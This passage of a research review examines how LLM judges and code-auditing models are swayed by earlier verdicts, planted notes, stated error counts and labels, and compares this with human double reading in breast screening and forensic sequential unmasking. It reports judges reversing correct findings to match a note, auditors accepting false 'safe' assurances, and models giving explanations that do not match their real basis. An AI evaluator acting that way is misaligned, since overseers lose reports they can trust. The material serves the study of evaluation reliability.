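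The warning worked better on the compliance messages. Among those that Llama had classified correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.4% with and without the invented wrong label, and it switched to that label in only seven of 163 cases. The warning did not fully protect GPT-4.1's ability to correct Llama's errors. It corrected 66 of 222 without seeing Llama's label and 50 when it saw the label. Step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection either, since GPT-4.1 then corrected 82 of the 222 errors without the label but still only 50 with it.

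A warning can also make a judge reject correct advice. Brown and colleagues always made their note contradict the judge's original verdict, so the note was correct whenever that verdict was wrong. Given the note without a warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 18% of its correct verdicts and 30% of its incorrect ones. A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced these figures to 5% and 12%.

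The warning removed more helpful changes than harmful ones in percentage points, as the researchers emphasise, but harmful changes fell further in proportion, by 72% compared with 60%. If changing an incorrect verdict counts as a hit and changing a correct one as a false alarm, d′ rose from 0.39 to 0.47. After the warning, Sonnet changed its verdicts much less often but was hardly better at distinguishing incorrect verdicts from correct ones. Only about a third of the helpful changes came from better investigation. In most of the others, Sonnet seems to have agreed with a note that happened to be right.

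How these judges failed helps explain why more reasoning does little to fix the problem. In 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, the judge investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion, and then reversed it to match the note. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the work because the supposed expert had failed it. Requiring Sonnet to cite evidence for every requirement reduced its harmful changes only from 18% to 16%. Both Claude judges were also more likely to defer to the note in longer investigations, although difficult tasks may cause both the longer investigations and the deference.

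### Reference scores for noisy judges

Shared scores can help if judges use the scale inconsistently. A judge that gives the same answer a 3 one time and a 4 the next may become more consistent if it sees an example of a 3. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for human raters and cite Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*. That study supports the point only indirectly, because nobody in it rated a message after seeing another person's score. Instead, models predicted how young smokers would rate messages about quitting. The best predictions were right 45% to 49% of the time when the model had the person's profile and seven of their earlier ratings, compared with 33% to 39% without those ratings. Someone's past ratings evidently reveal how that person uses a scale.

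Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested the idea more directly. Their judges scored four answers to each of 1,753 questions in separate calls, and a result counted as correct if the best answer received the highest score. Showing the judge a scored answer to a different question raised accuracy by one or two percentage points from 71.7%. An example from an unrelated category worked as well as one from the same category, which suggests that the example helped the judge use the scale rather than understand the subject. Averaging eight scores for each answer raised accuracy to 81.5%, and adding the example then made no real difference. Inconsistent judges can therefore gain far more from repeated scoring than from a reference score, and repeated scoring does not show them anyone's opinion of the work.

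A reference answer to the same question carries more information and changes many more judgements. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found that adding a reference answer labelled with the top score of 5 changed between 35% and 49% of each judge's scores, across five judges. The changed scores may be better ones, as earlier research cited in the paper found that reference answers improve accuracy.

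*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested judges with reference answers and with other people's opinions. Judges rated right answers 1.59 points above wrong ones on a five-point scale without the reference answer, and 3.30 points above with it. This overstates the benefit because the right answer they rated was the reference itself, so they only had to notice the match. When judges instead saw six people's views on the question, Mistral-7B rated an identical answer higher if all six were right and lower if all were wrong. GPT-4o and three other judges did the reverse, so a correction that suits one judge could make another worse.

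### When the prompt states the number of errors

An error count in the prompt can also influence how many errors a model reports. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) gave six models 123 short passages by English learners, each with three to seven errors. The prompt gave no error count, the true count, two more, or two fewer. Another version said only that the passage contained errors.

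Yang scored the answers in two ways. The count score compares only the number of errors reported with the true number:

count score = 2 × the smaller of the two numbers ÷ their sum.

The location score measures whether the reported errors overlap with the real ones, and gives more weight to avoiding false reports than to finding every error. Each pair in the table gives the score without a number, then with the true number.

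| Model | Extra errors reported when the stated number rose by four | Count score | Location score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.74 | 0.81, 1.00 | 0.36, 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.28 | 0.58, 0.99 | 0.20, 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.61 | 0.86, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.54 | 0.76, 0.99 | 0.28, 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.27, 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.25, 0.34 |

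The GPT and Claude models reported almost whatever number the prompt gave them. The Gemini models hardly responded to that number, but they reported too few errors in every condition, so this may not reflect a general resistance to such cues.

GPT-4o's answers on one passage show why the count score is a poor measure of detection. The passage contained four errors. When the prompt didn't say how many there were, GPT-4o reported one, correctly changing "theirselves" to "themselves", and got a count score of 0.4. When the prompt claimed there were six, it reported the same error and five false ones, mostly supposed spaces before punctuation. Its count score doubled to 0.8, although it had still found only one real error.

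Telling GPT-5.4 the true number of errors greatly improved its count score but did not improve its location score. Sonnet's location score rose substantially, so the number may have helped it choose which errors to report. In a second test, the models corrected 83 passages, and Yang compared their edits with those of two human annotators. Giving the models the true number raised their count scores by an average of 0.22 and their edit scores by only 0.04.

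Yang does not claim this is anchoring. Telling a model that a passage contains exactly six errors and asking for all of them is close to instructing it to list six, so the models may have just complied. In either case, the stated number acts much like a threshold for flagging errors. For one passage, Haiku reported 11 errors when the prompt gave no number and two when it said there were two. All six models had better location scores when the stated number was two below the true number than when it was correct, probably because they left out their more doubtful reports, which improves scores on this measure.

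Some real evaluations include such cues. Yang cites a 2024 competition on finding errors in clinical notes, where the prompt for the GPT-4 baseline stated that each note contained one error or none. A test can supply a number and still measure detection if it also checks the content of the answer. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) does this for scientific papers. It gives model reviewers the score that human reviewers gave, then measures whether the scores match and how many of the human reviewers' points appear in the model's review.

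## Model code auditors given another tool's findings

A static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, can give a judge more specific information than an error count, including where to look. It can warn that a number might be too large for the operation on line 13, or report that an earlier line already rules this out. Developers now pass such findings to language models that audit code for security flaws, and both kinds of finding can be wrong. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) reviewed 1,080 samples of AI-written code and found 61% of them secure. The analyser CodeQL classified 80% as secure, so at least 19% of the samples were insecure but classified as secure.

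In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether models notice mistakes in another tool's findings. Models accepted false assurances that a safety check exists much more readily than false alarms that one is missing.

### How a note is made and how the code refutes it

The code came from PrimeVul, a collection that pairs vulnerable functions from real C and C++ programs with their repaired versions. The main set had 187 pairs from 60 projects. The model received one version at a time, reasoned step by step, and then judged it "vulnerable" or "safe".

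One function in the multimedia software gpac uses a number called pps_id as a position in an array. In the vulnerable version, line 11 rejects values above 255 but allows negative ones, which fall outside the array. The repair adds a test for negative values to the same line.

Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser, which lists risky operations such as array lookups, divisions and memory releases. For each operation, it records the conditions that always hold when the program reaches it, and any concern about what the function fails to guarantee. In the vulnerable gpac function, the concern is that pps_id could be negative.

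The researchers made a false assurance by replacing this concern with a claim that line 12 checks that pps_id is at least zero. Line 12 reads "return -1;", so it checks nothing. They made a false alarm by taking a repaired function, deleting the note about the new check and restoring the old concern. In the gpac function, line 11 shows that the restored concern is wrong.

Other conditions gave the model no notes, all the true notes, only the true notes about operations that the repair affected, or only true notes about other operations. The prompt described the analysis as exact for the function's own code, so a model could reasonably accept a false note. It is harder to explain why models would accept one kind of note but not the other when both come from the same tool.

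### What true and false notes did

True notes hardly helped. Showing deepseek-chat all of them raised its accuracy by two percentage points (95% interval −3 to +7), and showing it only the notes about the relevant operations raised its accuracy by six points. Both gains could be due to chance. Notes about other operations had no effect.

The models' main weakness was telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones. Without notes, deepseek-chat caught 45% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged about 27% of the repaired ones. The same model with reasoning switched on, which Liu and Gao call deepseek-flash, caught 78% and wrongly flagged about 60%. Both pairs of rates give a d′, a measure of discrimination, of roughly 0.5, so reasoning seems mainly to have lowered the model's threshold for flagging a function.

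The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts with true notes, then with false notes about the same operations.

| Model | Vulnerable code: true notes, false assurance | Repaired code: true notes, false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75, 64 | 67, 79 |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87, 90 | 37, 55 |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97, 83 | 29, 32 |
| qwen-plus | 88, 87 | 31, 39 |

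With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had caught with true notes, and caught only one that it had missed with them. With false alarms, it cleared eight repaired functions that it had not cleared with true notes, and still cleared every one that it had. The false alarm led the model to examine the operation, where it found the supposedly missing check and took it as a reason to clear the function. A true note that only listed the check was less effective at getting the model to clear the function.

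The 11-point drop overstates how much the false assurances misled deepseek-chat. On vulnerable code, the true notes include a correct warning about the flaw, so the drop reflects both losing that warning and receiving a false assurance. Relevant true notes had raised the model's catch rate by about six points over no notes. If that gain applies to these functions, the false assurances lowered the catch rate by only about five points compared with no notes, which is weaker evidence of over-reliance than the table suggests.

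The design also rules out calculating d′ for false notes. Only vulnerable functions received false assurances and only repaired ones received false alarms, so neither kind of note has both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate that d′ requires.

### Measuring the pull of a false note

Accuracy is a poor guide to how much a note influences a model that flags nearly everything, because a false alarm cannot make such a model flag much more. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far verdicts moved towards the false claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

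assurance shift = share judged safe with false assurances − share judged safe with true notes

alarm shift = share judged vulnerable with false alarms − share judged vulnerable with true notes

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The assurance shift was calculated on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on repaired ones. A negative shift means that the false note backfired. For deepseek-chat, the assurance shift was about +0.08, slightly smaller than the loss in accuracy because two of the missed functions received no verdict. The alarm shift was −0.12, so the difference between the two shifts, the asymmetry, was about 0.20. If false notes only made a model more or less willing to flag functions, the asymmetry would be close to zero.

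Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four model configurations, where the asymmetry averaged +0.13. They then wrote down their hypothesis and analysis before testing seven more models from four companies. The mean asymmetry across these seven was +0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. Four of the seven models caught significantly fewer flaws when given false assurances, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

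The measure does not fully remove the effect of a model's general leaning toward one verdict. A model that flags most functions has many verdicts that an assurance could turn to "safe" but few that an alarm could turn to "vulnerable", which by itself produces a positive asymmetry. That leaning would not produce a negative alarm shift, so the finding that false alarms backfired is the more convincing part of the result. One of the seven models, kimi-k2.6, flagged 79% of functions even with true notes, and neither kind of false note had much effect on it.

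### Whether the models checked the notes

The written answers suggest why assurances had more influence. By an automatic count of phrases such as "false positive", deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms and 28% of false assurances. The count misses some objections, but two model annotators also estimated a higher rate for alarms (70% to 81%) than for assurances (43% to 50%) across the full set of answers. When models received an alarm, they typically went to the operation and quoted the check that protected it, but they more often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on. Liu and Gao infer that models start searching for a check when they read that it is missing and stop when they read that it exists.

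Qwen-plus was an exception, disputing 45% of false assurances and 36% of false alarms. When it disputed an assurance, its verdict was right in 35 of 37 cases.

False assurances may also be harder to refute. A model can reject an alarm by finding one adequate check, but rejecting an assurance requires showing that no adequate check exists. Models are often bad at noticing what is absent. *AbsenceBench* (2025) reports that models struggled to identify text removed from a document even when they had the original. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of the object in each of 452 images, and nine recent vision-language models recognised that the part was gone in 40% to 70% of cases, compared with 98% for people.

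To separate willingness from ability, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim in the notes against the code, without auditing the function.

| Claim in the note | Share the model rejected |
|---|---|
| False assurance | 76% |
| True assurance | 2% |
| False alarm | 79% |
| True concern | 45% |

The model rejected false assurances almost as often as false alarms, so it could refute most false assurances when asked. The other two rows show that it was far better at recognising a false assurance than at telling a false alarm from a justified concern. If rejecting a false claim counts as a hit and rejecting a true one as a false positive, d′ is about 2.8 for assurances and 0.9 for alarms and concerns.

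It may therefore seem vigilant about alarms partly because it readily dismisses them. On repaired code, where the alarms are false, an auditor that dismisses every alarm looks the same as one that checks carefully. But an auditor with this habit would miss real vulnerabilities that the other tool had correctly flagged.

Ability may still explain part of the asymmetry. Of the 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model rejected every false assurance about the vulnerable function in 36 and every false alarm about the repaired version in 48. Liu and Gao ran this check on only one model.

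### A checklist that ended the search

True notes can also reduce accuracy if a model checks nothing beyond them. In a pilot with 30 pairs, deepseek-chat judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without notes and in 11 with them. When Liu and Gao presented the same facts as a checklist of obligations, the number of correct pairs fell to five or six, because the model declared more functions safe once it had finished the list.

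The analyser's checklist seems to have narrowed the model's search. The model's statements about individual lines were almost always correct, and its mistakes were mostly omissions and errors of judgement. Such a checklist covers only the risky operations the analyser can recognise, but completing it can feel like completing the audit. People who start from an automated review may also be tempted to think they are done once they have checked its list of issues.

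The pilot is too small to show how large the effect is, and Liu and Gao do not report separate catch and false-alarm rates for it. The checklist may have raised the model's threshold for flagging a function as well as narrowed its search. When the model then reconsidered its verdicts in light of the concerns, it judged nine pairs correctly. It changed seven verdicts, five of them from correctly clearing a repaired function to flagging it.

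### Remedies inside and outside the audit

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table shows the percentage-point change in deepseek-chat's catch rate under false assurances for seven of the eight.

| Remedy | Tested on | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | Main set | +18 |
| Same rewording | New functions | +8 |
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | Main set | +11 |
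| Print the cited line beside the note | Main set | No effect |
| Remove all assurances | Main set | No effect |
| Give a verdict before seeing the notes, then reconsider | Development set | +5 |
| Check notes in a separate call and hide the rejected ones | Development set | +6 |
| Check notes in a separate call and show which ones the code contradicts | Development set | +13 |
| Same separate check | 300 unseen pairs | +12 |

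The benefit of rewording the assurances was not confirmed on new functions. In the first test, the model caught 16 more vulnerable functions and missed one it had caught before, a result that remained significant after correction for the number of remedies tried. On 66 new functions, it gained ten and lost five, which could easily be due to chance. Liu and Gao had picked the best of four remedies on the same functions they used to measure its benefit, which tends to favour a remedy that did well by chance. The false assurances also did less damage on the new functions, so there was less to recover. After this failure, they chose remedies on one set of functions and tested the best one once on another.

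Instructions have had limited success with other tools too. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results AI agents received from web searches and calculations. Telling six models to verify results that conflicted with their stored knowledge reduced their use of false search results from 75% to 70%, and of false calculations from 40% to 30%. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) also found only modest gains from prompts that encouraged scepticism.

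Showing models the cited line beside the claim did not help, which weakens the idea that they simply do not look. In the gpac case, this remedy would put "return -1;" beside the claim that line 12 checks pps_id. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. When two Qwen models adopted false calculations, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%. A model may need to decide explicitly whether a claim is true before the evidence against it affects the verdict.

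A separate check makes the model take that decision. In one call, the model marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quotes the relevant line. In the next, it audits the function using the notes and a list of the refuted claims. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's catch rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. Qwen-plus's rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

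The remedy gained 12 points, but false assurances had lowered deepseek-chat's catch rate on these pairs by only six points compared with true notes, and that difference was not significant. The remedy therefore probably did more than remove a bad influence. Every false assurance in the experiment concerned the check that the repair would add, so refuting it came close to giving the correct critique. For example, telling the auditor that the code contradicts "pps_id is at least zero" identifies the flaw. Refuting a false assurance about a harmless operation would help much less. Hiding the refuted claims removes the bad influence without supplying the critique, and it gained only about half as much on the development set.

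The separate check may also discard good warnings, since deepseek-chat rejected 45% of true concerns when it checked them. Its accuracy with relevant true notes did not change on the unseen pairs, but that figure combines vulnerable and repaired functions, so fewer false alarms could have offset missed flaws. Qwen-plus's detection rate was five points lower when it had true notes and the separate check, though the difference was not statistically significant. Checking also doubles the number of calls, although the extra ones are short.

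Removing the assurances is cheaper, but it lowered deepseek-chat's catch rate by ten points when the notes were true. Asking for a verdict first was the only remedy that made true notes measurably useful, raising accuracy by five points when the model saw all of them. It did little against false assurances, and combining it with the separate check added no protection. Liu and Gao did not test it on the unseen pairs.

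It is hard to tell from one set of functions how much protection a model needs. Qwen-plus seemed unaffected by false assurances on the main set, but on the unseen pairs they lowered its catch rate from 89% to 78%. When Liu and Gao pooled the sets afterwards, false assurances lowered the catch rates of both qwen-plus and deepseek-chat by eight percentage points.

### Labels without a reason

An earlier tool may pass on only its verdict. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and 435 non-vulnerable counterparts. Some prompts added that an automated security analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". Every function appeared with both labels, so the labels did not indicate which functions were vulnerable.

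The table gives the catch rate and false-alarm rate for four of the models, in percentages, with the d′ values these rates imply.

| Model | "Safe" label | No label | "Vulnerable" label | d′ in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61, 51 | 73, 63 | 89, 84 | 0.25, 0.27, 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20, 18 | 33, 28 | 46, 39 | 0.08, 0.14, 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 | 28, 23 | 52, 49 | 69, 68 | 0.16, 0.07, 0.05 |
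| GPT-5.2 | 90, 89 | 90, 86 | 81, 78 | 0.10, 0.21, 0.12 |

Claude flagged far more functions when they were labeled "vulnerable" than when they were labeled "safe", but the label did not make it better at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones. The same pattern held across the study, which also varied the author's reputation and the wording of the task. For each percentage point the catch rate rose, the false-alarm rate rose by 0.99 points.

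Not every model followed the label. GPT-5.2 flagged fewer functions when told that an analysis had found them vulnerable. Mistral Small 3 also went against explicit labels, but it followed a softer statement that the code had passed or failed the security checks. In five other models, the softer wording reduced the effect of a reassuring label on the catch rate from 11 points to four, but an alarming label with that wording still changed the rate by eight points.

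Even without a label, the models discriminated poorly between vulnerable and sound code (Claude's d′ was only 0.27), so the experiment cannot show what a label would do to a competent auditor. Shifting the threshold can also be a reasonable response to a label that the prompt presents as genuine. Shahriar and colleagues object that closer inspection of sound code should find no flaw, so false alarms should not rise. That would be true of an auditor who could tell sound code from vulnerable code, but these models mostly could not.

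The models' explanations are better evidence that something went wrong. Shahriar and colleagues report that models often changed a verdict to "vulnerable" without naming the real flaw. GPT-5.2 began to flag nine vulnerable functions when told that a principal security engineer had written them. It identified the real flaw in two, was partly right in two and was clearly wrong in five. One function could crash if its input contained duplicate names, but GPT-5.2 reported a pointer problem that did not exist. This evidence is limited because there are only nine cases, they concern the code author's reputation rather than an earlier label, and the prompt limited explanations to ten words.

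Newer models make the same kind of mistake without that cue. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 64 pairs of functions in which the vulnerable version used memory after releasing it. GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict 60% of the time but named the right type of flaw in only 16% of the vulnerable functions. Across the four models, about 60% of correct "vulnerable" verdicts came with invented or unverifiable claims. Catch rates based on verdicts alone, including Liu and Gao's, therefore probably overstate how many flaws the models understood.

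### Why a checkable claim can work differently

A label can only make a model more or less suspicious of vulnerable and sound code alike, because it gives the model nothing specific to check. A claim that pps_id could be negative directs the model to a place where the two versions differ. If the model looks there, it finds an adequate check only in the repaired function, so the same claim can raise the catch rate and lower the false-alarm rate. Relevant true notes raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by six points on vulnerable code and five on repaired code, though neither gain was significant.

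A specific claim that the model does not check has no such advantage and works much like a label. Liu and Gao's results suggest that models fail to check a claim more often when it is reassuring. A bare "safe" from an earlier tool and a detailed but false guarantee could both lead a model to miss the same flaw.

The two experiments also gave models different opportunities to check the code. Liu and Gao asked for step-by-step reasoning with line numbers, while Shahriar and colleagues told models to reply immediately with a verdict and a brief explanation. Labels might have less effect on a model that first had to trace the code. Consistent with this, labels moved verdicts by an average of 17 points for flaws that require following a program's state, such as division by zero, compared with 10 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Testing labels and specific claims on the same models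 with the same instructions would show how much of the contrast comes from the content of the finding.

How a finding reaches the model may also affect whether the model accepts it. Yang and colleagues gave six models false calculation results, either as the output of a tool the model had called or as information from the user. The models adopted 40% of the false results from the tool and 2% of those from the user. The conditions also differed in whether the models could use tools, so the source alone may not explain the gap. Still, Liu and Gao put their notes directly in the prompt, so an auditor that runs the analyser itself might be even more likely than their models to accept a false assurance.

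## An independent look before the earlier reasoning

Withholding earlier reasoning protects evaluators from its mistakes but also keeps them from using whatever was useful in it. The usual compromise is to have the evaluator examine the work alone and record a judgement, then read what others said and record a revised judgement.

Radiologists have long given each other this advice. In 2002 N. Thorne Griscom proposed that radiologists look at the images before reading the patient's history, and Zhang and colleagues recommend the same. *Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes* suggests that radiologists also assess a new scan before looking at earlier ones, and mention in the report if the earlier scans influenced them. The study's data don't show that this would help, since accuracy did not differ significantly between scans that followed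 another type of imaging and scans that did not. Breast screening offers better evidence, because many programmes have two people read every mammogram and some hide the first reader's decision from the second.

### What a second reader adds

Suppose each of two readers catches 70% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, the second reader also catches 70% of the 30% that the first one missed, which adds 21 points and brings the total to 91%. If the second reader catches only 35% of what the first one missed, the total is 80.5%. That could happen because some cancers are hard for everyone to see, or because the second reader copies the first one's verdict, and hiding the verdict prevents only the copying.

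This arithmetic includes only catches, but false alarms add up too. If each reader wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, and these mistakes are unrelated, together they flag 19%. Combined with a catch rate of 80.5%, that gives a d′ of 1.74, slightly below the 1.81 of one reader alone. A single reader who flagged more readily, until 19% of healthy women received false alarms, would have caught 82% of the cancers, so adding the second reader would have been wasted effort.

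In practice, an independent second reader can improve detection more than a single reader could by flagging more readily. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screening examinations. Two radiologists read each one without seeing the other's decision, and a woman went for further tests if either of them recalled her. The first readers found 616 of the 866 cancers that came to light at screening or in the following two years or so. The second readers found 82 of the other 250, or 33%, which raised the share of cancers caught from 71% to 81%. False alarms rose from 2,312 to 2,842, or from 2.4% to 2.9% of the women without cancer. Together, these changes raised d′ from about 2.5 to 2.8. A single reader who flagged more readily, with the same number of false alarms, would have caught only about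 74% of the cancers.

The 33% probably understates the second readers' skill, since some of the 250 cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram or may not have existed yet. The two readings were also not fully independent, because both radiologists could see whether the person who took the mammogram would have recalled the woman.

### Blinded and open second readings

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.12 million women in England to compare second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not. A third reader or a panel settled disagreements. The table also gives results from a Dutch study discussed in the paper, in which a woman was sent for tests if either reader recalled her.

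| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, first decision hidden | 82.4% | 3.1% | 2.80 |
| England, first decision visible | 82.6% | 3.3% | 2.77 |
| Netherlands, first decision hidden | 83.1% | 2.6% | 2.90 |
| Netherlands, first decision visible | 75.5% | 2.2% | 2.70 |

In England, when the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader did not recall her, the second did so in 2.3% of cases either way. The second readers therefore seem to have been swayed by decisions to recall but not by decisions against it, the reverse of Liu and Gao's code auditors. This matters because in most centres nobody asks for a third opinion when the two readers agree. Still, the difference in accuracy was small. Hiding the first decision was associated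 with about two fewer false alarms per thousand healthy women and no detectable change in the catch rate.

Even this small gain may not come from hiding the first reader's decision. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader could not see their decision, and they could not have been copying anyone. Centres that chose to hide decisions may have had better readers. The Dutch study is less open to this objection because the same programme alternated between the two procedures from month to month. The programme caught markedly fewer cancers when the first decision was visible, which suggests that second readers there accepted some of the first reader's decisions not to recall a woman. The two studies differ on which verdicts second readers copy, but neither gives any sign that seeing the first verdict improved discrimination between women with and without cancer.

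In Scottish breast screening, second readers start without the first reader's opinion but can choose to look at it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 examinations and found that second readers agreed more often with more experienced colleagues. A junior reader may be right to defer to a senior one, and agreement had no significant relationship with how many cancers a pair found, although the study covered only 11 readers. The records did not show who had looked at the first opinion, so the study could not determine which second opinions were independent.

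### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

FBI analysts once wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint linked to the Madrid train bombing belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) suggests that the analysts may have been biased by the facts that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented someone accused of terrorism. According to *Biased and Biasing*, an official inquiry also pointed to circular reasoning. An examiner who already has the suspect's print in view can find the features they are looking for in an ambiguous, smudged print. Laboratories can keep a suspect's religion from an examiner, but they cannot withhold the suspect's print, because the examiner has to compare it with the smudged one.

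In *Letter to the Editor- Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) instead proposed controlling the order in which examiners see evidence, a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner analyses the print from the crime scene and records its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the examiner may still revise the first analysis, but only within limits, and must document each change. Similarly, a handwriting expert would study the disputed document before seeing a sample of the suspect's writing.

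An expanded version covers all the information in a case. Examiners start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. CSAFE describes a worksheet on which they name each piece of information and its source, rate it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and write down how they will limit any harm it could do. Such a procedure is easier to follow in a laboratory than elsewhere, and *Decision-making at the crime scene* says it remains unclear how investigators at a scene could do so.

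Some critics object that context makes forensic decisions more accurate. Sequential unmasking partly answers this objection, since it delays relevant information and excludes only what is irrelevant. But it assumes that examiners' first look will still influence their conclusions after they see the remaining information, and an experiment with death investigators casts doubt on this.

In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (2022), Dror, Wolf and colleagues gave 252 respondents four real cases of death from a single gunshot. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs. They also read an account of the death, with photographs of the scene, which the researchers had written and edited to suggest either suicide or homicide. Some saw the autopsy photographs first and others the account, and all gave a verdict after each part.

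The totals for each verdict shifted by an average of 45% when the account came second and by 16% when the autopsy came second. People's final verdicts mostly followed the account in either order. When the published counts are added up, the final verdict matched the account in 193 of 262 answers (74%) from people who saw the autopsy first, and in 141 of 272 (52%) from people who saw the account first. Looking at the autopsy independently first did not stop people from following the account, and whatever they saw last seems to have carried extra weight.

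Between 37% and 56% of the final answers were missing, depending on the group and the case, so the exact percentages are unreliable. There was also no correct verdict to compare the answers with, and an investigator who makes the final ruling on a death should consider its circumstances. The first look did provide a record of what people concluded from the autopsy alone. In one case, 22 people called the death a homicide after seeing only the autopsy, and two called it a suicide. After they read the suicide account, three called it a homicide and 28 called it a suicide. A court that saw only the final verdicts could easily conclude that the autopsy itself pointed to suicide.

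### Deciding before seeing an AI's advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested similar delays on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had not detected that ingredient in the photograph.

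Some participants saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing the advice and could then revise, or had to wait 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers found no significant differences between these three delays and mostly report them together. The table gives the percentage of questions on which people picked the right ingredient.

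| | No AI | Advice at once | Delayed or optional advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |

The delays more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did far worse in those cases than with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that the delays lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right, from roughly 72% to 67%. If these rates held elsewhere, delaying the advice would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 80% of the time.

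If the people who decided first did about as well as the three groups together, about 49% of them would have picked the right ingredient before seeing the wrong advice and only 27% after it, so many gave up a right answer. Recording an answer evidently doesn't make people stand by it. Participants also tended to prefer the versions in which they did worse when the AI was wrong, so reviewers may well skip the first look if they are free to.

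### Model judges that work before they decide

A model judge can take an independent look by solving the problem itself. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) reported that judges copied mistakes from the answers they were given, and that they did better when they first wrote their own solution and used it as a reference. The judge needs to write that solution before it sees the answers, or it can copy their mistakes into its own working.

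Developers can get an independent look by using a fresh context, a new conversation that contains the work but not the discussion that led to it. Starting a new conversation is not enough if it includes the earlier reasoning. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was no stricter with its own answers when it acted as a separate judge, while Claude caught far more of DeepSeek's mistakes when it could not see the reasoning. Liu and Gao's code auditor improved only modestly when it was asked for a verdict before seeing the notes.

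Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a stricter order of work to see whether judges rationalise, that is, let an irrelevant cue influence the verdict and then explain the verdict as if it rested on the evidence. Five small open models each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main test, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. Two people checked 100 pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

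The judges saw each pair in five conditions. The blind condition had no labels. The "true" condition labelled one summary as a language model's work and the other as a traditional program's, although a language model had written both summaries in these pairs. The flipped condition swapped the labels, and the placebo condition attached a credible but meaningless badge. In the reveal-after condition, the judge gave a verdict with the swapped labels and could change it after seeing the "true" ones.

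Tapwal and colleagues compared three procedures. In the first, the judge gave a verdict and explained it. In the second, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, called "proof before preference", it wrote notes on those criteria with supporting quotations, and could not change the notes afterwards. It then scored the summaries using only the notes, and the scores determined the verdict. The table gives the range across the five judges.

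| | Plain verdict | Criteria first | Proof before preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a tie, no labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Called a tie, "true" labels | 0% | 8–22% | 83–93% |
| Preferred the summary labelled as a language model's | 75–100% | 66–92% | 4–9% |
| Changed verdict after the reveal | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |

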